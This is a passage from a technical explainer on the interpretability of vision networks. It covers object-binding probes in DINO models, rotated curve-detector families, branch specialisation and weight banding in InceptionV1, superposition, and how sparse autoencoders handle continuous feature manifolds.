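The DINOv2 result reflects more than class recognition. The quadratic probe outperformed both a probe that classified each patch and then compared the classes, and simple measures of similarity between the two patch vectors. Li and colleagues also built an image with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. Early layers grouped similar surfaces, middle layers increasingly picked out the individual car, and later layers grouped the cars by class. By the final layer, the probe often gave a probability near 1 that patches from the two identical cars belonged to the same object.

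The model probably uses position to distinguish the identical cars. Patches with the same content initially differ only in their position codes. Without that difference, their queries, keys and values would be equal, and attention would give them the same output. A probe for a patch's position became markedly less accurate around layer 21 of 24, which fits the late merging of the cars.

### Distance, appearance and class

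Two patches of one object are usually close together and similar, so a probe can score well without detecting objects. Li and colleagues cite Mehrani and Tsotsos, who argued that attention groups patches by similarity of low-level features rather than by object.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. One of the models was DINOv3, a later version of DINO with four registers built in. On photographs from the COCO collection, the average probability that the probe gave to two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. An exponential curve fitted the decline well:

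$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c,\qquad \lambda\approx5.5\text{ patches},\quad c\approx0.43$$

Here *d* is the distance between the patches. CLIP showed a similar decline, and MAE had almost no signal to begin with. On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object patch pairs in the smallest objects but 61.6% in the largest.

As Singal acknowledges, the decline is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to have similar features. It appeared with three types of probe, but all three were trained mostly on pairs of nearby patches, which may explain part of it. The value of *c* is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe links distant patches of different objects.

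Singal found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even when the distances matched. The gap was only about 5 to 6 points for a simple threshold on the similarity of the two vectors. The probe's signal therefore depends partly on class, and it would work better for a dog beside a chair than for two dogs.

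### Evidence that the model uses the grouping

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues first compared the probe's scores in one layer with the attention weights in the next, using an image with two identical cars and a boat. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers. They conclude that the model uses the probed information to direct attention, but the scores and weights share only about 3% to 4% of their variance, and appearance or distance could influence both. In deeper layers, some background patches received a lot of attention although the probe assigned them to other objects. Li and colleagues suggest that these may be the high-norm patches that registers replace.

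In their second test, they took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses in layer 18 of DINOv2 and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then retrained a simple segmentation layer on top of the network. Its mean IoU fell from 44.1 to 39.2 for classes and from 35.1 to 28.2 for individual objects. Replacing the same part with its average over the true object instead raised the score for individual objects from 35.1 to 37.0 but lowered the score for classes from 44.1 to 43.6.

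The segmentation layer is not part of the original model, so its losses show only that the shuffled part carries useful information. Shuffling also raised DINO's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, which is better evidence that the model depends on this part of the vector. However, the part may carry more than information about object binding, and Li and colleagues do not report shuffling a random part of the same size for comparison. They also say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

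*Objects as Addresses* (2026) found that in some attention heads, patches of the same object attend to a common region of the image, even when the patches look different. With two buses, for example, the patches of each bus had their own shared region. These patches have similar queries but don't necessarily attend to each other. The study isolated the part of the query that interacts with the spatial layout of the keys and edited it in a selected head. In DINOv2 and most of the other models tested, the edit redirected attention towards the other object.

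Grouping patches by this part of the query also separated objects of the same class. It scored 0.615 on an index where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, compared with 0.289 for the same procedure on the final layer's features. This agrees with the late merging of the red cars and suggests that individual objects are best found inside particular heads. The edit is the most direct evidence that a component uses object-specific information, because it changed where the head attends. It does not by itself show that the model's final output depends on that head.

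Some of the grouping signal seems to come from contours. *I Walk the Line* (2026) identified heads in which neighbouring patches attend to each other when a curve continues across the border between them. Removing these heads reduced a binding probe's performance more on images of objects than on scrambled images.

### Models trained to produce masks

Segment Anything (SAM) is a model that outlines whatever object a user clicks on. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) describes a transformer that encodes the image, a second component that encodes the click or box, and a small decoder that combines the two into a mask. SAM was trained on 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, according to *Adapting SAM with Dynamic Similarity Graphs* (2025), so its object masks are not evidence that grouping develops without explicit training.

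SAM would still be a good subject for circuit analysis, because when a user clicks on one of two identical cars, the model must select that car and not the other. But researchers have done little such analysis on segmentation models. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to compare medical segmentation models trained on different datasets, calls mechanistic analysis of these models "largely unexplored". It looks for features that explain why a model fails on images from another dataset and edits them to correct the failures, a different task from tracing how the model assigns a pixel to one object or another.

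## Wiring patterns that recur

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors respond to different things, but within each family the detectors share roughly one pattern of weights and differ mainly in its angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call a repeated arrangement like this a circuit motif, a term biologists use for wiring patterns that recur in networks of genes or nerve cells. Someone who has understood a motif in one circuit can recognise it in others.

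### Rotated copies of the same weights

A function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a matching way, that is, if *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*). Convolution makes a network equivariant to shifts. If a plate moves to the right in a photograph, the activity it causes moves to the right in every channel.

InceptionV1 has no such built-in property for rotation. But when a curve rotates, one curve detector stops firing and the next one starts, so rotating the image has about the same effect as reordering the neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, trace this behaviour to a symmetry in the weights. Let $W_{i\to j}(p)$ be the weight from an early neuron with orientation *i* to a later neuron with orientation *j*, at offset *p* from the filter's centre. If $R_r$ is a rotation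 by the angle *r*, then

$$W_{i+r\,\to\,j+r}(R_r\,p)=W_{i\to j}(p)$$

In words, if both neurons' orientations shift by *r*, the grid of weights between them turns by *r*.

Take four early and four later curve detectors, each 90 degrees apart, with invented 3×3 grids. These are the weights between early and later detectors of the same orientation, starting with the arch and turning anticlockwise:

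$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\2&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\2&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&2\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&0&2\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the 16 pairs of neurons has a grid of nine weights, for 144 weights in total. The formula reduces the 16 grids to four, one for each difference in orientation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). In the real weights, a difference of 0 degrees gives excitation and a difference of 180 degrees gives inhibition.

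This symmetry carries equivariance from one layer to the next. Suppose the early neurons are already equivariant, so that after the image rotates, neuron *i* + *r* has the activation at $R_r\,p$ that neuron *i* had at *p*. The input to the later neuron *j* + *r* is then

$$\sum_{i,p}W_{i+r\to j+r}(R_r\,p)\,a_i(p)=\sum_{i,p}W_{i\to j}(p)\,a_i(p)$$

which is exactly what neuron *j* received before the rotation.

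Real families follow the formula only approximately. A square grid fits onto itself when rotated by 90 degrees but not by 36, and the ten curve detectors are unevenly spaced anyway. Olah and colleagues chose four example neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, and did not measure how closely the whole family follows the pattern. They also found families with "holes", where an expected member is missing.

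Other transformations produce families too. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the larger ones usually in later layers. Colour detectors come in different hues. If a detector responds to one hue on the left and the opposite hue on the right, swapping the hues is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs become more common. For example, one neuron detects a person to the left of an animal and another detects a person to the right.

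To check their interpretation, the team trained a network whose architecture forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond the same way regardless of rotation. Its mixed3b layer developed counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, fur and small-bump detectors, which the team counts as a successful prediction. However, they matched the neurons by eye, and the network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it.

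### Where a family gets its orientation

A family of oriented detectors can develop from unoriented parts. High-low frequency detectors, for example, are built from texture factors that have no orientation, and their orientation comes entirely from how excitation and inhibition are arranged in space. Similarly, mostly unoriented detectors for colour and for black and white combine into neurons that respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other.

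The reverse also happens. For example, a neuron could detect a purple spot surrounded by green. At the spot's left edge, green is on the left and purple on the right, and at its right edge the order is reversed. The neuron can therefore take excitation from a differently oriented colour-contrast detector at each point around the spot. Its response does not depend on orientation, because a spot looks the same from every angle. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the earlier weight pattern with inputs and outputs swapped.

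In the third arrangement, the neurons in both layers are oriented, as in the connections between early and later curve detectors. The connection between two neurons then depends only on the difference between their orientations. For instance, a horizontal line detector is excited by colour changes across the line, from top to bottom, and inhibited by colour changes along it. This holds for every hue, so the circuit detects the orientation of the colour contrast regardless of which colours are involved.

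### Union over cases

InceptionV1 also uses merging to recognise a dog's head from either side. Two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and later neurons are excited by both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

They were surprised to find it, because a simpler solution exists. A neuron could respond to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, which would cover both directions without separating them. Inhibition lets the network reject such a jumble. If *l* and *r* are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, an idealised version of the circuit computes

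$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)+\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)=|l-r|$$

Suppose a left-facing dog gives *l* = 10 and *r* = 2, and a jumble of dog parts gives 6 for both. Without inhibition, the two pathways would add up to 12 in both cases. With inhibition, the dog gives 8 and the jumble gives 0. The circuit therefore behaves somewhat like an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

Complex Gabor neurons form the same kind of union, responding to an edge whichever side is lighter. They need no separate inhibition because the paired Gabor filters already have opposite weights.

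The spatial arrangement also fits the explanation. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side, and the final neurons' excitation extends in a different direction for each pathway, which puts the snouts at the same point. But the real circuit is more complicated than the formula, because information about parts of the head also reaches the later neurons by routes that bypass both pathways. The best evidence that the pathways work separately is an edit Olah described in his conference slides, in which removing a right-facing detector made the network worse at recognizing animals facing right.

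### Branches that specialise

Some patterns involve whole layers. AlexNet has two branches that exchange no information until after the second layer, because its designers trained it on two processors. They noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other.

Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that the same split returned when they retrained AlexNet, when they divided the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places. InceptionV1 has similar specialisation in its 5×5 branches. In mixed3a, this branch holds 32 of the 256 neurons but all nine detectors that contrast colour with black and white. If each neuron's place were random, the probability of this would be

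$$\binom{32}{9}\Big/\binom{256}{9}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch that has a fifth of the layer's neurons. *Branch Specialization* puts the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. Such figures overstate the case a little because the team chose the neuron families after looking at the layer, but no reasonable correction would make chance a likely explanation.

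Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation, because the 5×5 branches have the largest filters and these might suit curves. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the curve detectors in mixed3a are not in that layer's 5×5 branch.

The article suggests that specialisation reinforces itself during training. If the first part of a branch happens to contain a few colour detectors, colour features are the easiest for the second part to build, and those features make additional colour detectors in the first part more useful.

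The team examined InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches, to find out whether branches create this division or only make it visible. They applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between the two layers. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate high from low frequencies. This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide by frequency. A small network with four branches in its first layer did divide this way. Two branches were mainly black and white, at high and middle frequencies, and two were for colour, at middle and low frequencies.

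The evidence is thinner for later layers. In AlexNet's later layers, the clusters are so small that the team could not rule out noise. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples of branch specialisation in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, in the 5×5 branch and one 1×1 branch, but these examples do not establish how much of a branch is specialised.

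### Horizontal bands in the last layer

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Weight Banding* that the weights of most neurons in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 form horizontal stripes. The pattern is so regular that its discoverer took it for a bug. Each such neuron's weights differ between the top, middle and bottom of its grid but hardly change from left to right.

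All three networks then average each channel over the whole image, a step called global average pooling, which discards position. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the bands preserve some positional information. For example, if a neuron responds to sky above grass, its average still indicates that the sky was on top.

They tested this on a simplified network that reliably developed bands:

- **Photographs turned by 90 degrees:** the bands became vertical, so they reflect something in the photographs and not a fault in the software.
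- **No pooling:** the bands disappeared. The final layer could now use all 7 × 7 positions, which gave it 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted its training images.
- **Pooling along rows only:** the last layer lost its bands, but clear bands appeared in the layer before it.

The third result surprised the team. Their explanation does not obviously predict it, because this network preserved vertical position information to the end. Rotating the photographs had the same effect in all three larger networks. AlexNet, which has no global average pooling, has no bands. Removing this pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling cannot be the only cause.

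### Why symmetry appears without being built in

The training photographs probably explain much of the symmetry. Small patches contain edges and curves at every angle, so a detector that is useful at one orientation is likely to be useful at others. Most whole scenes look natural when mirrored but not when turned upside down. This matches the progression in InceptionV1 from rotated copies in early layers to mirrored pairs in the middle and bands at the end that vary only from top to bottom.

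Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if a network as a whole is exactly equivariant and its weights are identifiable, then every layer is also equivariant for some way of transforming the hidden activations. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only in trivial ways, such as the order of the hidden neurons.

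A network with one hidden layer shows why. Let it compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where σ is the non-linear step, and suppose that mirroring the image, written *M*, never changes the output:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1Mx)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)\quad\text{for every image } x$$

The left side is also a network, with $W_1M$ as its first layer. Both networks compute the same function, so by identifiability they differ only by some reordering *P* of the hidden neurons:

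$$W_1M=P\,W_1,\qquad W_2=W_2P^{-1}$$

According to the first equation, mirroring all the filters only reorders them, so each filter must be symmetric or have a mirrored partner. The second equation requires the next layer to weight both partners equally, which is the union-over-cases pattern.

The full theorem covers deeper networks and other transformations if three conditions hold. The equivariance must be exact for every possible input. The weights must be able to absorb a transformation of the input or output, as in $W_1M$ here. And the weights must be identifiable, ignoring neurons that are inactive or duplicate others. Mathematicians have established this last condition for several kinds of network, including those that use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as their non-linear step, but it remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*,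 so a pair of neurons can pass a signal through unchanged. The theory also leaves out skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers.

Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny photographs, with a penalty for treating an image and its mirror image differently. When the first layer used tanh, its filters were symmetric or had mirrored partners, some with reversed signs, which tanh allows. With GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU, many filters instead had a negated copy, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input. In a network with an attention layer, two of the eight heads swapped attention patterns when the image was mirrored.

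The paper presents the theorem as an explanation for the symmetric weights that researchers find in trained networks. But InceptionV1 does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it uses ReLU and, like any ordinary classifier, does not give exactly the same scores to every image and its mirror image. The theorem does not imply that a nearly symmetric function must have nearly symmetric weights. The mismatch is larger for rotation, because training on upright photographs does not push a classifier to give the same answer when they are upside down. The theorem therefore does not explain the rotated curve detectors, which are part of a network that is not rotation-equivariant as a whole.

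### Measuring symmetry and sorting features by it

The theorem also doesn't specify how the hidden activations transform, which makes symmetry hard to measure. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) measure it without specifying the transformation, because an equivariant layer's activations for an image and for the rotated image must determine each other exactly, whatever rule connects them. They tested this approach with a Sobel filter on all 65,536 black-and-white 4-by-4-pixel images. On a scale where 1 means each output fully determines the other, a half turn scored 1, because it only reverses the filter's sign, and a quarter turn scored 0.195.

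This calculation is impractical for real networks, so Schlesinger and colleagues compare which images have similar activations before and after the transformation. Augmentation, which adds transformed copies to the training images, usually made these similarities match more closely, but it did not guarantee equivariance. How well augmentation works also depends on the transformation. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a small transformer trained on three-dimensional shapes learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size much more easily than distortions that alter angles.

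A single score for a layer does not show which features are copies of each other. The OpenAI team found its families by looking through neurons one at a time. Gorton's group crosscoder, the sparse autoencoder variant that distinguished curves from lines by their symmetry, automates this search. It takes mixed3b's activations at one point in a photograph and predicts the activations at the matching point in 32 versions of that photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images). The layer has 480 neurons, so each feature has 32 × 480 = 15,360 strengths, in one block of 480 for each version.

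Turning a feature then only requires reordering its blocks. To compare features *i* and *j*, Gorton tries every reordering *g* and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(\mathbf f_i,\ g(\mathbf f_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional. An arch and a cup match poorly at first, but they should match well once we shift the blocks of one by eight places, or 180 degrees.

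When the features were plotted by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the team's hand-made families. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct clusters. The evidence is mostly visual, though, and Gorton compared the ordinary features by plain cosine similarity, without trying any rotations, so some of the improvement may come from the measure rather than the new training method.

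## Features spread over several neurons

The curve detectors suit neuron-by-neuron study because each has roughly one function. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 have several, such as 4e:55, which fires for both cats and cars. Images that Olah and colleagues optimized to activate it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. The dog-head neurons that respond to heads facing either way differ from 4e:55 because the two orientations are views of the same thing.

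Polysemantic neurons like this one make weights hard to interpret, because a connection from 4e:55 could carry evidence of a cat or a car. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into features with one meaning each, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

### The car signal in the dog neurons

The network forms a separate car signal before mixing it with others, which counts against the explanation that neuron 4e:55 only reflects trouble telling cats from cars. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars cleanly, excited by wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and by car windows at the top. The next layer has no equally clean car detector. Instead, the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

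Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves neurons, since a layer can store a car feature without a dedicated neuron. Later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely occur together. The mixing is visible in the weights, but its purpose is an inference. *Zoom In* does not measure how well later layers separate the two signals.

### Three features in two neurons

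A direction in a layer is a list of strengths, one per neuron. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* points out that a single neuron's direction has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so the directions of different neurons are at right angles. A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it stores three features, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

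Suppose that one neuron detects beagles and the other poodles, and that a car makes both fire. The three directions are

$$v_{\text{beagle}}=(1,0),\qquad v_{\text{poodle}}=(0,1),\qquad v_{\text{car}}\approx(0.7,\,0.7)$$

Three neurons in the next layer could recover the features from the two activations, $n_1$ and $n_2$, by computing ReLU($n_1-n_2$) for beagles, ReLU($n_2-n_1$) for poodles and ReLU($n_1+n_2-10$) for cars. The table shows their outputs when each feature present has a strength of 10.

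| In the image | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Beagle output | Poodle output | Car output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beagle and poodle | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The next layer detects each feature correctly when it occurs alone. But when both dogs appear at once, it wrongly detects a car and misses both dogs. This kind of error is called interference, and it results from storing three features in two neurons.

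Interference gets weaker as a feature is spread over more neurons. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 for identical directions. A feature spread evenly over *n* neurons has an overlap of $1/\sqrt n$ with each of them, which is 0.7 for two neurons and 0.1 for 100. A layer with *n* neurons has at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A wide layer can therefore hold many more features than neurons, as long as few features are active at once.

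### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions without knowing in advance what they mean. It takes a layer's activations at one position in an image, a list of numbers *x*, and computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The first formula is the encoder. It turns the neurons' activations into a longer list of feature activations $f_i$, none of them negative. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds up the results to approximate *x*. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

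$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases when many features are active at once. It includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

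In the example with two neurons, the SAE could reconstruct the activations (7, 7) as a beagle and a poodle, each at a strength of 7, for a penalty of 14λ. It could also reconstruct them as a car at a strength of about 10, for a penalty of about 10λ. Both reconstructions are accurate, so the penalty favours the car. It also favours a car for the activations (10, 10), even if the photograph shows two dogs. Like superposition, the SAE relies on the assumption that the features rarely occur together.

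Researchers choose the number of features and the value of λ. A larger λ gives descriptions with fewer or weaker features but makes the reconstructions less accurate. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, researchers initially hoped that each direction would represent a single concept and that its activation would reflect intensity or confidence.

### Dictionaries for the first five layers

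In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained SAEs on the five layers that the OpenAI team had catalogued by hand. The training activations came from ten positions per ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often to save computation. Each SAE processed 5 billion activations during training. In the table, the number of features is the number of neurons multiplied by Gorton's expansion factor.

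| Layer | Neurons covered | Expansion factor | Features | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

In the last two layers, each SAE covered only one branch. Gorton reasoned that a feature probably stays in the branch whose filter size suits it best. This is plausible for curves, which are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, but an SAE trained on one branch captures only part of any feature that extends over several.

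To find out what a feature detects, Gorton optimized images for it and looked at photographs sampled at random from ten bands between zero and the feature's highest activation. For curve features, Gorton also used drawn arcs.

Some of the features had no clear counterpart among the neurons. One conv2d1 feature responds to a gradual change in brightness across its receptive field. The neuron that contributes most to it is conv2d1:44, which the OpenAI team had been unable to categorise. The SAE splits this neuron into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns.

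Neuron 3b:376 is a less extreme case. The OpenAI team had described it as an object boundary detector, and it prefers boundaries with fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both at the same orientation. The evidence for these splits comes from optimized images and photographs, and is weaker than evidence from controlled drawings would be. Gorton calls the study "a very early report" and believes its examples are typical, but does not try to show this systematically.

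### The gaps between the curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. The OpenAI team explained these gaps by the presence of double-curve detectors in the same layer. These neurons respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

A double-curve neuron responds to curves at two orientations, so its activation alone doesn't determine which one is present. Neighbouring curve detectors can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the neuron responds at 40 and 200 degrees, and an ordinary curve detector prefers 20 degrees. If both fire, the curve is probably between 20 and 40 degrees. If the double-curve neuron instead fires with a detector for 220 degrees, the curve is probably near 200.

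Gorton's SAE supports this account, since its curve features fill several of the gaps. Gorton shows this in tuning plots for some of the new features, but does not list the angles or count the gaps. This is still the study's best-supported result, because the drawn arcs test the features on a property the SAE was not trained to capture.

The double-curve neuron 3b:359 contributes mainly to three features. Two detect single curves, one for each of the neuron's orientations, and the third detects double curves. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a larger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

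This trend is consistent with the neuron storing two separate features, but differences between training runs could also change the highest activations. Training several SAEs at each penalty would make the evidence more convincing. The result also concerns how best to describe the layer's activity, so it doesn't show whether the network treats the two curves separately. Tracing the weights from the single-curve features to later circle and spiral detectors would show this.

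### Ten features or one circle

If an SAE finds curve detectors between the known ones, a larger SAE might find more between those. Orientation is continuous, so there is no obvious limit to how many could be found. The ten neurons might be ten features, or ten samples of a single circular feature. Researchers call such a continuous shape within a layer's activations a feature manifold.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have trouble with features that lie on a circle. Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which describe every orientation exactly. An SAE with *n* evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one active captures at least $\cos^2(180°/n)$ of the squared length of any point on the circle. This minimum is 90% for 10 features, 98% for 20 and 99% for 40. Each additional feature slightly improves the fit to the same circle.

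*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs' loss kept falling as they divided the circle more finely, and levelled off only after dozens of features. The number of curve features an SAE finds is therefore a poor guide to how many the network has. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that an SAE will use its features to divide common manifolds more finely and miss rarer features altogether.

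Fel and colleagues found one group of directions that stayed active for curves at every orientation. They call the many separate curve features an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, so the researchers' views partly overlap.

The argument is stronger against the SAE's features than against the ten neurons, which came from training the network itself. Each of the ten has its own weights, bias and ReLU, and each later neuron has separate weights for each of them. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the ten neurons' directions have a role in the computation that the directions between them lack.

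Separate detectors can produce a continuous loop in the activations. For example, ten neurons could have bell-shaped tuning curves of the same shape, with peaks spaced 36 degrees apart. As a curve in the image rotates through 360 degrees, the ten activations trace a closed loop, changing smoothly and returning to their starting values. The loop and the ten detectors are then two descriptions of the same activity.

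Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, defend this double description in a case they could test. They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. Ten features in the model's early layers each respond to a range of counts, and usually two are active at once. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors.

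The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance. The ten features reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. When they replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about the line break.

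Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as valid. The separate features are easier to find because researchers can use an SAE-like method without knowing what to look for, but they break the mechanism into many small interactions. The curve is simpler to reason about once someone knows which quantity to plot. The researchers also found the ten features again in dictionaries of other sizes, although some had split further, which suggests that the division is not entirely arbitrary, at least in this model.

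### What would count as a single feature

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah proposes continuity as one reason to treat several features as a manifold. For example, if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days probably belong to one continuous representation. Curve orientation is a good candidate by this standard, because a curve halfway between two detectors' preferred orientations is still an ordinary curve and partly activates both.

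Olah also asks whether some set of one-dimensional features is an especially natural way to describe the manifold. The answer for curves is less clear. The ReLU is a reason to choose the ten neurons, but their uneven spacing and the need for double-curve neurons suggest that covering the circle matters more than the particular orientations. Finding detectors at different angles in copies of InceptionV1 trained from different random weights would further support this view.

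The proposal also implies that a curve of strength *s* and orientation θ should appear as *s* × *m*(θ), where *m*(θ) is the point on the loop for that orientation. A fainter curve would then move the activations towards zero without changing their direction, while turning the curve would change the direction. Every orientation has its own ray from zero, so a manifold is equivalent to an infinite collection of ordinary features. Olah adds that the smaller components of a manifold may be needed to keep nearby points distinct, so whatever lies beyond the main circle is not necessarily noise.

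An intervention would give better evidence than the shape of the loop. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations in language models by grouping the directions of an SAE (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). They moved a model's internal state along a circle during a modular addition task, and its output changed as predicted. A comparable experiment for curves would move the activations of mixed3b along the orientation loop while the photograph stayed the same. If later detectors for circles and spirals responded as they do to a turned curve, the network would be using the loop. Testing orientations that no single neuron covers well would be especially informative.

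### Model or method

The features an SAE finds on the circle may also be unstable. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating every SAE direction by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine where the features go. Two SAEs that start from different random weights could divide the circle at different angles and have no features in common, yet describe the layer equally well.

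InceptionV1's curve representation is less symmetrical than this, and many of Gorton's features closely match the known neurons, which suggests that something in the layer fixes their orientations. But the features in the gaps match no known neurons. Repeated training runs could show whether these features return at the same orientations. The three SAEs that Gorton compared for 3b:359 cannot show this because they had different penalties.

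Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with their own method, which uses groups of directions, on artificial data made by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. The three variants of their method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. However, the data followed exactly the structure their method assumes. The score also counts only the single unit that best matches each shape, so an SAE that divides a circle among many features scores poorly even if those features together reproduce it well.

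*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) agrees that the SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction, not a coherent treatment of continuous shapes. But groups of features from an ordinary SAE still recovered the arrangement of concepts such as colours and days of the week, and features that belonged together could be identified from how they activated together. An SAE's features may therefore be usable as pieces of a manifold if researchers do not interpret each piece separately.

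Fel and colleagues ran a test on DINOv3, a modern vision model. They first reduced the precision of its activations in steps to see how accurate a reconstruction needs to be. Classification and segmentation performance barely dropped as long as about 80% of the variance remained, while depth estimation required about 90%. They then calculated how many bits each method needs to describe the activations to a given accuracy.

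Much of the difference comes from stating which features are active. Choosing 10 groups out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each group has three directions and an SAE has to choose 30 of the 3,000 directions individually, that takes about 239 bits:

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{10}\approx78,\qquad \log_2\binom{3000}{30}\approx239$$

The full calculation also counts the activations, the remaining error and the dictionary. Groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3. Even when the researchers allowed 16 directions per group, each group effectively used only about three on average. These results suggest that activations in DINOv3 come in small groups, but a shorter description may not be closer to the steps that the network performs.

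An SAE tends to split a continuous feature into pieces, while a grouping method may join separate features that merely occur together. One group in DINOv3 covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and images optimized along a path through it change smoothly from leaves to florets. These images alone do not show whether DINOv3 has learned one continuous feature or two separate ones, because gradually changing the mix of two features' directions could also produce a smooth series.

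## Finding circuits automatically

Explaining neurons by hand is slow. The OpenAI team spent months on a few of InceptionV1's neurons, and the ten curve detectors are only about a thousandth of the network. Automatic circuit discovery uses a program to search for circuits.

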